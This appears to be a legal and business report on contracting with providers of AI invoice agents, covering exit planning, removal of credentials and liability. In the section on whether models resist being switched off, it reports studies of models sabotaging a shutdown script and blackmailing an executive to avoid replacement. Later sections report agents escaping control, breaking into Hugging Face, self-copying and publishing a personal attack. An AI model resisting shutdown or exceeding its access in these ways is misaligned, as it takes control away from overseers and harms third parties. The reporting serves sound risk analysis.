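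Comparing AI agents with human contractors would require those logs to record four times for each incident: when it happened, when a monitor first flagged it, when a person first understood it, and when the injured party heard about it. The Medicare portal incident happened on 19 June, no monitor flagged it, a person understood it by 12 August, and the injured party heard about it on 10 September. Providers that use both clerks and AI agents could record these times for both.

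If incidents involving AI agents take longer to discover than other incidents but no longer to report afterwards, customers should use their bargaining power to get monitors and log searches. If the delay comes mostly after somebody understands the incident, as it may have with the wiki, customers need shorter reporting deadlines and a penalty for missing them. The European Supervisory Authorities already publish yearly figures on major incidents under DORA, and could add how many involved an AI agent.

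Incidents that nobody discovered would still be missing. To estimate those, a provider could stage 50 harmless incidents, such as a payment request with a changed bank account, in a copy of the invoice system and give the same 50 to its clerks. It would count how many the AI agent reported unprompted, how many it admitted when asked, how many the monitor flagged, and how many the clerks reported, and record how many hours each took.

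## Ending the service and removing the AI agent

A customer whose provider keeps missing its targets, or reports incidents late, can end the contract. The exit plan then has to keep suppliers paid while the work moves to another provider or back to the customer. If an AI agent does the work, somebody also has to remove it from the customer's systems. Some customers will have to do this even though they wanted to keep the service, because a model developer can withdraw the model that the AI agent runs on.

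### An ordinary exit, step by step

Suppose the invoice provider still uses clerks, and the manufacturer gives three months' notice on 1 March. The clerks go on paying invoices until 31 May, at the usual service levels. In April they show the new provider's staff how to do the work, including which suppliers send every bill twice, whom to call at the warehouse, and how to treat credit notes. The lawyers writing for SCL note that providers often have to keep a library of such know-how for this purpose. For the last few weeks the two teams work side by side.

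Some of the clerks may move to the new provider. In Britain, the TUPE regulations generally transfer employees assigned to the work on their existing terms, and many other countries have similar rules. The clerks who move take with them knowledge of the work that nobody wrote down. On 31 May the old provider hands over the invoice records, and the manufacturer closes the old team's accounts. The old provider then deletes its own copies of the data and confirms this in writing.

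A provider that has already lost the customer has little reason to handle the exit well. Contracts therefore often fix the price of exit help in advance, and the customer can hold back part of the final fees until the successor is working properly.

### What DORA and the Data Act require

DORA makes much of this compulsory for financial firms in the EU. According to its text on EUR-Lex, a firm must be able to end an ICT contract if the provider significantly breaches it, shows weaknesses in managing ICT risk, or undergoes changes that could affect the service. The firm must also be able to end the contract if it prevents regulators from supervising the firm effectively.

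For critical or important functions, the firm also needs a documented, tested exit plan and an alternative it has already identified. The provider must keep providing the service during a transition period. DORA doesn't set the length of that period, only that it must suit the complexity of the service. *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), by the compliance vendor Orbiq, summarises the detailed rules on testing, which call for realistic scenarios that include sudden and lasting interruptions.

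FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* relays a warning from Copla, another vendor, that a firm can have the legal right to terminate a service and still find it impossible to move in practice.

The switching rules in the EU's Data Act protect customers in every industry. They have applied since September 2025 to "data processing services", a category that includes most cloud services. *Chapter VI*, a copy of the rules from the law firm Hannes Snellman, sets out the timetable. The provider can require at most two months' notice. It then has 30 days to complete the switch while the service continues, and the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data before the provider erases it. A customer that gives notice on 1 February 2027 could switch between 1 April and 1 May and retrieve its data until at least 31 May.

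If the transition cannot technically be completed within 30 days, the provider must justify this within 14 working days of the request, and may take up to seven months. The customer can extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.

Until 12 January 2027, the provider may charge for the switch, but no more than its direct costs. After that date, it may not charge for the switch at all. The customer still pays ordinary fees until the contract ends, and a fixed-term contract may include a proportionate penalty for leaving early.

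Some of these rules may change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed their position on a package that would amend the Data Act. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that three-way negotiations would follow, so the existing rules still apply. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a July draft that would exempt many heavily adapted services, and smaller providers, from most switching duties under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The draft would also state expressly that proportionate early termination penalties are lawful.

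Whether the Data Act covers an AI agent depends on how the customer buys it. DLA Piper (2025) expects most sellers of software as a service to have to comply, which would include the seller of a finished AI agent. The Act may not cover a provider that runs the whole invoice function, because its recitals describe services that customers can set up themselves with minimal involvement from the provider, and a negotiated outsourcing deal hardly fits that description. Greenberg Traurig calls the definition contested and says it is unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only move its data. The manufacturer would be wise to write its own exit terms and treat the Data Act as a fallback.

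### The same steps for the invoice AI agent

| Step | What changes when an AI agent pays the invoices |
|---|---|
| Notice | The customer also needs a right to suspend the AI agent at once, without waiting for the notice period to end |
| Continued service | The provider must keep a tested model running for a customer it is about to lose |
| Transition help | The successor's AI agent can process the same invoices in shadow mode before it pays any |
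| Knowledge transfer | The provider hands over files instead of training people |
| Staff transfer | Probably nobody moves, since an engineer who maintains AI agents for thirty customers is not assigned to this one |
| Return and deletion of data | The data now includes logs, stored memory and search indexes, and some of it may have gone into training a model |
| Withdrawal of access | The customer revokes keys and tokens as well as passwords, then looks for anything still running |

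Knowledge transfer changes most, because what the clerks knew about suppliers now sits in the AI agent's instructions and settings, and in the tests its engineers built. Mayer Brown says an integrator should hand over prompts and system instructions, configurations, custom code, evaluation sets, documentation, support procedures and training materials. It should also hand over runbooks (written procedures for operating the system and fixing common faults) and the orchestration logic (the rules that determine which tool or AI agent acts next). The customer should be able to export its logs in a usable format and keep any licences it needs during the transition.

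Of these files, the evaluation set and the logs are more useful to a successor than the prompts. Engineers adjust a prompt until it works with one model, and the same wording may work less well with another. The evaluation set can test any AI agent. If the manufacturer already keeps 1,000 test invoices to check for drift, it can use them to find out in a day whether the new provider's AI agent handles credit notes. The logs are similarly useful because they show which invoices the old AI agent held and how the finance manager's team decided each one.

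SCL's lawyers give reasons why a provider may refuse to hand things over. It may regard its AI as proprietary, and the replacement supplier is probably a competitor. The training data may belong partly to third parties. Customer data may be in a large shared store (a data lake) from which the provider can't extract it. The Data Act doesn't solve this, because it lets providers withhold trade secrets if doing so doesn't impede or delay the switch. According to Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act*, the customer can take its input and output data and any applications and settings it can use independently. The manufacturer would get its invoices and payment records, but perhaps not the instructions the AI agent followed to read them.

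The parties can settle most of this by dividing the files. The manufacturer gets anything specific to it, such as the delegation of authority, the rules for individual suppliers, the test invoices and the logs. The provider keeps its general software and licenses it to the manufacturer for perhaps six months after the exit. Mayer Brown advises customers to negotiate these rights before signing, when they have the most leverage. The manufacturer should also collect its files every quarter rather than wait for the exit, since a bankrupt provider may have nobody left to send them.

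### Data that has trained a model

A provider can delete an invoice from a database because software can find the record, but training a model on that invoice leaves no separate record to find. A large model consists of billions of numbers, and each training example changes many of them slightly. No single number holds a supplier's bank details afterwards, so the provider can't pick out one customer's data and return it, although the model may still reproduce parts of it.

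The dependable way to remove data from a trained model is to retrain it without that data. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. The provider has to plan for this before training begins.

Other methods adjust a finished model so that it appears to forget. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). With methods that also tried to preserve general usefulness, models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After the researchers compressed the models, as companies routinely do, the figure rose to 83 percent. A provider could honestly certify that its model had forgotten the manufacturer's data, then undo the forgetting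 by compressing the model.

The customer therefore has to protect itself before any training begins. SCL's lawyers describe a range of arrangements. The customer can insist on a separate copy of the AI, trained only for its own use, which the provider can delete entirely. It can contribute its data to a shared system and benefit from what other customers contribute. Or it can share low-value data and keep the rest separate.

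Many AI agents that process invoices don't need to be trained on customer data, because they can look up past invoices in a search index, which is easy to delete. Mayer Brown advises customers who don't want such training to prohibit it explicitly in the contract, for logs and outputs as well as the original data.

### Removing what the AI agent leaves behind

Clerks who leave stop working. An AI agent stops only when nothing can start it and no system will let it in.

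The customer should let the payment queue empty before it revokes the invoice AI agent's credentials. If it cuts off access while 40 payments are in progress, it has to find out which ones the bank accepted, or the successor may pay those again. The agent may hold a password, several keys and a number of tokens, which are codes that let software into another system without signing in each time. Changing the password may leave the tokens working, so the customer has to revoke each token in the system that issued it.

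Scheduled tasks are easy to miss because they may do nothing for months. A job that emails suppliers a statement at the end of each quarter could keep running long after everyone thought the AI agent was gone. Copies of the agent may also remain on a test server or at a backup site. Stored memory, the notes an AI agent saves between tasks, can contain bank details. It can also contain bad guidance, such as a note that one supplier's bills need no matching order, which would mislead any successor that inherited it.

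The AI agent may also have started other agents. Suppose it created a helper to convert currencies and gave that helper its own key. No person made the helper, so it may not appear in any document. The customer can find it only by checking the records of every account and key that the AI agent created.

Most published figures on AI agents without an owner come from surveys by companies that sell tools to find them. Counts of forgotten machine credentials are better evidence. GitGuardian, which also sells such tools, checked keys it had found in public code. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl* (2025) reports that 70 percent of the valid keys it detected in 2022 still worked. These leaked keys may not be typical, but their owners had years to cancel them.

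Cloudflare, an internet security company, reported that it replaced thousands of credentials after attackers stole them from its login supplier, Okta, in October 2023. It missed one token and three machine accounts because it wrongly believed they were unused. The token belonged to a connection with Moveworks, which sells an AI assistant for employees. In November the attackers used these credentials to reach Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database.

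A customer that rents a model directly can easily check whether anything is still running by looking in its usage records for any key used after the exit date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains how to export these records, broken down by key and model.

### When the model developer withdraws the model

Anthropic currently gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to that model fail after the retirement date. On 23 November 2026, it gave exactly 60 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Earlier notice periods were longer. The August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months, with a qualification, and Claude Opus 3 had 189 days.

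Anthropic says it will not retire its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, before 9 November 2027, a year after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year. An invoice provider with a three-year contract should therefore expect to replace its model two or three times.

Customers can receive the same retirement notice through several companies, and the dates may differ. Anthropic's retirement dates don't apply to platforms its partners operate. Under its *Model Support Policy*, DigitalOcean, which hosts other developers' models, may adjust its support periods to match a developer's schedule. The policy lists the end of support for Claude 3 Opus as 25 February 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic retired the model on its own service.

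Retiring a model can force customers who have no contract with its provider to change their systems on the provider's timetable. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June. Make, which sells software for automating office tasks, had built both models into its product. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make told its customers that any automation using those models would fail after that date and that they had to choose a replacement themselves.

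Sixty days leaves little time to test a replacement model. If the invoice provider takes ten days to pass on the notice and the manufacturer wants a month in shadow mode, about 20 days remain to adjust the instructions and fix problems. The contract should require the provider to forward such notices within two days and to keep a second model tested and ready. The manufacturer should also have the right to leave without penalty if the replacement fails its tests, because a veto over changes gives it little protection when the old model is about to be withdrawn.

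A developer can also break an AI agent without retiring the model it runs on. In October 2026 Anthropic changed the newest version of its interface by removing the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. Requests that still include those settings return an error.

Governments can also force a replacement. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Most were to stop immediately, but some, including the Defense Department, had six months to phase it out. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the president's order, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate Pentagon designation. An agency that replaced the models in the first week would have paid for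 a change that the March ruling made unnecessary, at least for a time, while one that waited would have risked disobeying the president. No contract could have given either agency more notice, but a tested alternative would have reduced the expense of switching early and the risk of waiting.

### Whether models resist being switched off

Kolt's warning that some AI agents might resist termination now has some experimental support. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems to solve one after another. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would trigger a program to shut down the computer. The model could edit that program. Across more than 100,000 trials of 13 models, several sometimes sabotaged the program, and some did so in up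 to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

The results depended heavily on wording. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the developer's hidden instructions, where a provider would normally put it. The models may have been trying to finish their work, which doesn't require a wish to survive, but a customer trying to stop a payment run would have the same problem either way.

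In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company, where each discovered that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had written the emails to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. In a version where Claude had to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it decided the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it decided it was being tested. The researchers knew of no such case in actual use.

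No AI agent prevented anybody from switching it off in OpenAI's incidents of 2026, though the German wiki and the removed monitor came closest. The best-documented resistance to a model's retirement came from people. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a passionate movement of users who fought to keep GPT-4o. It also reports one observer's view that the model had encouraged this by catering so well to what they liked.

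The invoice customer can easily guard against the AI agent resisting removal by shutting it off through a system the agent can't control. For example, when the bank cancels a key, it stays cancelled whatever the model writes. The customer should never rely on the agent to remove itself, or on its report that it has done so.

### A threat to the provider, a switch for the software

The threat of termination puts pressure on the provider, which would lose its $30,000 monthly profit, but not on the AI agent. It works only if the provider believes the manufacturer could leave. If leaving would take seven months and cost $200,000, a provider whose AI agent makes 300 errors a month can reasonably guess that the manufacturer will tolerate them. A model developer has even less to fear from losing one customer, and it can end the relationship itself on 60 days' notice.

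The customer can cut off an AI agent's access without anyone's cooperation, even if the provider is bankrupt. It can stop the agent for an afternoon while investigating a strange payment and then restart it with little trouble, which would be awkward with forty clerks. If an AI agent of unknown origin sends forged invoices, the customer can block the sender's messages but can't stop the agent from trying other companies.

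About 455 invoices still arrive every working day after the customer cuts off a faulty AI agent's access. If the customer has nobody to pay them, it will soon feel pressure to switch the agent back on.

### Rehearsing the exit

A rehearsal has to show that the manufacturer could stop the AI agent today and still pay its suppliers. On a quiet Saturday, the finance manager could revoke every credential without calling the provider, then time how long the bank takes to refuse a test payment of $1. The manager should also be able to list every payment in progress and match them to the bank's records.

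The manufacturer then has to find out how many invoices its own staff can pay by hand. At five minutes an invoice, 10,000 invoices take 833 hours, the monthly work of more than five full-time employees. If only two people are available, they can pay about 3,800 a month. The plan must state which suppliers come first and where the other staff would come from. Those two people should also pay a few hundred invoices by hand to check that five minutes is realistic.

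For the longer exit, a team that has never worked on the AI agent should rebuild it on a different model, using only the files the manufacturer already holds. Suppose the old agent gets 990 of the 1,000 test invoices right and the rebuilt one gets 940. The 50 extra errors, and any questions the team has to ask the provider, are signs that the files are missing knowledge or that the instructions don't suit the new model.

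To test the removal, somebody could hide a harmless leftover beforehand, such as a scheduled report with its own key, and see whether the removal team finds it. A team that misses it has probably missed other leftovers too. The manufacturer should repeat the rehearsal whenever the model changes, and at least one rehearsal should assume that the provider has gone bankrupt and can't be reached. After a real exit, the manufacturer should keep watching the closed accounts through at least one quarter-end, when forgotten tasks are most likely to run.

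## Who pays when an AI agent causes loss

Removing an AI agent prevents further losses, but to recover money already lost, the customer needs a legal claim against somebody who can pay. Such claims are slow and uncertain even when people did the work, as the bleach maker Clorox has found in its dispute with its IT provider, Cognizant.

### Clorox and the service desk

Cognizant ran the service desk that Clorox's employees called when they lost a password. Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack* dates the companies' first services agreement to 2013. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the simple procedure Clorox says it gave the desk. Staff had to send callers to MyID, Clorox's verification tool. If MyID was unavailable, they had to check the name of the caller's manager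 and the caller's MyID user name. After a reset, they had to email the employee and the manager. Clorox says Cognizant repeatedly confirmed that its staff were following the procedure.

On 11 August 2023 an intruder phoned the desk several times, asked for passwords and got them. Carrier Management quotes a recording in which the intruder says he can't connect without a password and the worker offers to provide one. Clorox says the desk's staff also reset the second login check and changed the phone numbers that received login codes. Three days later Clorox noticed suspicious activity and took some systems offline. It struggled for weeks to make and ship products.

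Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025 for $380 million plus punitive damages. About $50 million of the $380 million is for repairs, and the rest is for products Clorox couldn't ship. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists four claims: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. Cognizant blamed Clorox's own "inept" security. It said Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* prints Cognizant's reply in full.

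The contract capped damages and excluded consequential losses (knock-on losses such as missed sales). But Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that the contract made exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit proceed. The judge also declined to strike out the $380 million claim, and treated password handling as a critical security function rather than a minor administrative task. No court has yet decided whether Clorox's account is true or whether Cognizant was grossly negligent.

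The contract gave Clorox a written procedure to compare with the recordings, a possible way around the cap, and a defendant that can pay. Cognizant's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports operating income of $843 million for the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the whole claim. But the contract didn't stop the calls, and Clorox is still in court more than three years later. A few test calls might have shown that Cognizant's assurances were wrong. Software that refused to issue a password until MyID had confirmed the caller's identity would probably have stopped the intruder.

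If an AI agent had answered those calls, Clorox could have brought the same claim for breach of contract. Gross negligence would have been harder to prove. California courts define it as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. When a worker gives a stranger a password, that conduct may meet the definition, and the worker's employer is liable. With an AI agent, a court would probably look at the people who built, tested and supervised it. If tests had shown that the agent skipped the check for one caller in fifty and managers launched it anyway, Clorox would have a strong case. If the agent had passed 10,000 test calls before failing, the liability cap might apply, even though Clorox's loss would be the same.

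A customer can avoid this difficulty by basing the exception on an event. For example, the cap might not apply when a person or an AI agent issues a password without the agreed check.

### Whose act it was

A customer suing its own provider seldom has to prove whose act caused the loss, because the provider promised the result. The question matters much more to outsiders, such as suppliers who deal with the AI agent or people whose data it leaks.

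An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be an employee or a legal agent under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. When a clerk carelessly emails a supplier's bank details to the wrong company, the clerk's employer is normally liable, even if it trained and supervised the clerk well. If an AI agent does the same thing, there is no careless employee for the employer to answer for, so the supplier may have to prove that the provider itself was careless or that the software was defective.

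American law on electronic contracts is clearer. The E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review at the time. As Baker McKenzie explains, the Act stops anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent made it, provided the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A program can therefore form a contract, but a court still has to decide whom it binds.

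*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had not given the agent actual authority to buy a sponsorship, but the organisers could have argued that it had apparent authority, because he had let it negotiate for him and they reasonably believed it could agree to terms. Yao would use the log of the exchange to find where the agent went beyond the task its user had authorised.

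The invoice customer faces a similar risk if its AI agent promises a supplier higher prices. The customer can reduce that risk by telling every supplier in writing that only the purchasing manager can change a price.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, after its chatbot gave wrong advice on discounts. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Because it held the airline liable for its own carelessness, the tribunal didn't have to treat the chatbot as an employee. The decision doesn't bind American courts.

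In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company that sells the screening software instead of the employers that used it. Derek Mobley had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's platform, and every one rejected him. The rejections often came within minutes, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). Mobley alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday, the company rather than its software, was the employers' agent. The court found that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

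In May 2025 the court in *Mobley v. Workday* conditionally certified the age claims, so other applicants could join, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Smith Gambrell Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* says the group could include millions of applicants and warns that Workday and its customers may dispute who indemnifies whom. The court ruled on further motions to dismiss in March and June 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks the March order changed little, and Duane Morris notes that the June decision did not finally decide the merits. Even if Mobley wins, the theory may not extend to invoices, because it relies on discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents.

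*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the broadest theory, which comes from Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's legal technology centre. Gervais and Nay call AI systems "phantom agents" because their actions affect people's rights, yet the law doesn't recognise them as subjects. They would leave the systems' legal status unchanged and attribute their conduct to the people or companies behind them. Courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. To decide whether an AI system's conduct counts as intentional, a court would consider five factors: how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its designers built it to win people's trust, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and where the deployer used it.

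Suppose the invoice AI agent falsely tells a supplier that a cheque is in the post to gain time. Fraud normally requires somebody to know that the statement is false, and no person at the provider knew. Under this theory, a court might still treat the lie as the provider's own.

That could be very expensive in California, where the state's highest court has held that liability caps never apply to intentional torts, such as fraud or theft, however sophisticated the parties are, Wilson Elser reports. A provider could then face unlimited liability for a lie its AI agent told, even if no employee wanted it to lie. The rule is harsh because it was made for people who choose to do wrong, so courts should hesitate to apply it to a provider that tested its agent properly. They don't have to yet, because the five factors aren't part of any recognised legal test.

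Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that it didn't cause the harm, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

### A $2 million loss and a $600,000 cap

Suppose the invoice provider's AI agent ignores the rule about new bank accounts. In one month it sends 250 payments of $8,000 to accounts that a fraudster controls, and the bank recovers none of the $2 million. The customer still owes its real suppliers, so it must pay another $2 million. How much it can recover from the provider depends on the contract.

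| Contract term | Most the provider pays | Left with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Service credits are the only remedy for a missed service level | $2,500 | $1,997,500 |
| A cap of twelve months' fees | $600,000 | $1.4 million |
| A higher cap of three years' fees for AI faults | $1.8 million | $200,000 |
| No cap, because the customer proves gross negligence | $2 million | Nothing, if the provider can pay |

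The credits-only term is a risk in practice. Mayer Brown (2022) describes contracts under which a customer that receives service credits can't claim further damages. The customer should add wording to the contract that makes credits a price adjustment and leaves its other claims intact. It should also check whether the cap applies to each event, each year or the whole contract. If the $600,000 covers the whole contract and the provider has already paid $400,000, only $200,000 remains.

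Higher liability caps began as a compromise over data breaches. A breach can cost far more than the ordinary cap, but few providers will accept unlimited liability, so the parties often agree on a higher "super cap", according to JD Supra. The same compromise could work for AI faults if the contract defines them well. In the case of invoice 1041-A, the AI agent paid a duplicate because its search tool returned only exact matches. The provider could call that an ordinary software fault and offer $600,000, while the customer could call it an AI fault and ask for $1.8 million. Defining an AI fault by its result, for example as any payment outside the delegation of authority, avoids this argument because it doesn't matter which component failed.

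The exceptions to a liability cap can matter more than its size. *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* (Harvey, Parks and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual exceptions in American outsourcing contracts, including indemnity claims, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and breaches of confidentiality. The parties sometimes negotiate over gross negligence, although many states don't allow a company to disclaim liability for it. A provider is more likely to be able to limit its liability for ordinary negligence, but according to the National Law Review, even that limit may be unenforceable in California if the contract affects the public interest.

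Indemnities help less here than customers may expect. Many cover only claims by outsiders, and the $2 million is the customer's own loss. If an unpaid supplier sues, the provider may argue that the customer simply owes the supplier for goods. The indemnity should therefore expressly cover the cost of paying a supplier again. Indemnities also come with procedures, and Cognizant generally pays under its own only if the client makes a claim and gives Cognizant full control over the defence and any settlement.

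The provider can also pass on very little of the loss, because the model developer accepts little liability. The provider pays the developer about 20 cents an invoice, or $24,000 a year. If the developer were Anthropic, which usually caps its liability at twelve months' fees, the provider could recover at most $24,000 of the $600,000 it owed the customer, and only if it could show that Anthropic was liable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered business customers an indemnity against claims that their models' output infringes copyright, but that wouldn't cover a payment to a fraudster.

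A customer that buys a finished AI agent may be no better off than the provider. Terms.Law's *SaaS Contracts* gives the example of a $40,000-a-year subscription with liability capped at twelve months' fees. That cap would cover only 2 percent of the $2 million cost of a moderate data breach.

A high cap is useful only if the provider can pay. The invoice provider makes $30,000 a month in profit from this contract, so a payment of $1.8 million would use up five years of that profit. Unless the provider is large, the customer is relying on the provider's insurer.

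### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been withdrawing some cover for AI risks while selling new policies that cover them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers adopt, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

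Verisk's exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which covers injury, property damage and some advertising claims. That insurance would seldom pay for a misdirected bank transfer even without the exclusions. An exclusion in errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services, would hurt the invoice customer more. WR Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for that kind of policy. If the provider's insurer adopted it, the provider could sign a contract with a $1.8 million cap and have no insurance to cover its liability.

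The customer should check its own insurance policies too. Some crime policies cover money that an employee is tricked into sending to a fraudster. An AI agent isn't an employee, so the insurer might refuse a claim that it would have paid if a clerk had sent the money. A short amendment to the policy could settle this before a loss occurs.

New insurance policies are more directly useful. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells insurance linked to its AIUC-1 standard.

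The customer needs a policy that can be triggered by the size of a loss as well as by the rate of errors. In the month of the fraud, the invoice AI agent made 250 bad payments on top of its usual 100 errors, but its accuracy was still 96.5 percent. A policy that paid only when accuracy fell below 95 percent would not have covered the $2 million loss.

Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a single AI fault that harmed thousands of companies. Clerks at different providers rarely make the same mistake on the same day, but many providers may use the same model, so one fault could affect them all together. Insurers can respond by limiting their total coverage for each model, just as they limit how many houses they insure on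 one stretch of coast.

### When the victim has no contract

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and opened five customer datasets. Neither Hugging Face nor the datasets' owners had hired the agents. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The Attorney General argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards for testing, and missed or ignored signs that AI agents had escaped. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

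OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pointing to other laboratories may be a weak defence, because it suggests that OpenAI could have seen the problem coming.

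Foreseeability is likely to be central to many such cases. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that a company need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and that published incidents now put companies on notice. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but says it doesn't settle how to divide the blame. If the invoice AI agent broke into a supplier's system, for example, the developer, the provider and the customer might all have foreseen that AI agents sometimes do this, but a court would still have to decide how much each should pay.

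One of the two laws behind the California suit prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, with penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the penalties would be $400,000. If it counted 700 attacking AI agents, they would be $3.5 million, and if it counted a million misled customers, the maximum would be $5 billion. In an earlier case about medical implants, California courts counted individual misleading communications by Johnson & Johnson and ordered it to pay about $302 million.

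The other law concerns public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a whole community shares. Under it, the court could order OpenAI to remove the danger, perhaps with better isolation and monitoring. Such orders can also require payment. In a long dispute over lead paint, manufacturers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, largely to deal with paint in Californian homes.

Neither route is designed to compensate Hugging Face for the cost of its investigation. Penalties go to the government, and restitution returns money that OpenAI improperly obtained from people. Hugging Face could bring its own claim, but negligence law often excludes purely financial losses between strangers. Computer crime laws usually require intentional access, so Hugging Face would have to argue about whose intention counted. Baker McKenzie describes an early case in which a court found that an online marketplace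 would probably succeed under such laws against the developer of an AI browser agent. The court's order is on hold during an appeal.

A new European Union directive on product liability will make it easier for individuals to claim compensation. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants won't have to prove that the maker was careless. It compensates people for injury, property damage and lost data, but it doesn't compensate companies, so it wouldn't help Hugging Face or the manufacturer.

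### When nobody can find the deployer

All these claims require an identifiable defendant, so the manufacturer can't bring them if it pays $9,000 on a forged invoice from an AI agent of unknown origin. Even AB 316 doesn't help, because it only removes a defense, and the manufacturer still has to identify someone to sue.

In February 2026, an AI agent wrote and published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains open-source software, after he rejected its code. Yao reports that the agent's operator had given it broad freedom and hadn't read the post before it appeared. The operator later came forward but stayed anonymous, so the volunteer still had nobody to sue by name.

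In the United States, a victim can often sue an anonymous defendant as "John Doe" and ask the court to order banks, hosting companies and website owners to hand over their records. The bank account named on the forged invoice is probably the manufacturer's best lead, because banks are supposed to know who their customers are. But professional fraudsters tend to use other people's accounts and empty them quickly, and the search would cost far more than $9,000.

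Tracing gets harder if no company hosts the AI agent. Blycha and colleagues warn about unregistered, self-copying AI agents, and cite research by Anthropic from October 2026 suggesting that models may be able to copy themselves without a data centre. No customer pays for a copy running on a hacked computer, so the records would lead to the computer's owner, who is another victim.

The manufacturer may still have a claim against its own provider. If the provider's AI agent approved the forged invoice without matching it to an order, the provider broke the delegation of authority and owes the $9,000. Although the untraceable AI agent caused the loss, the provider had promised to guard against it.

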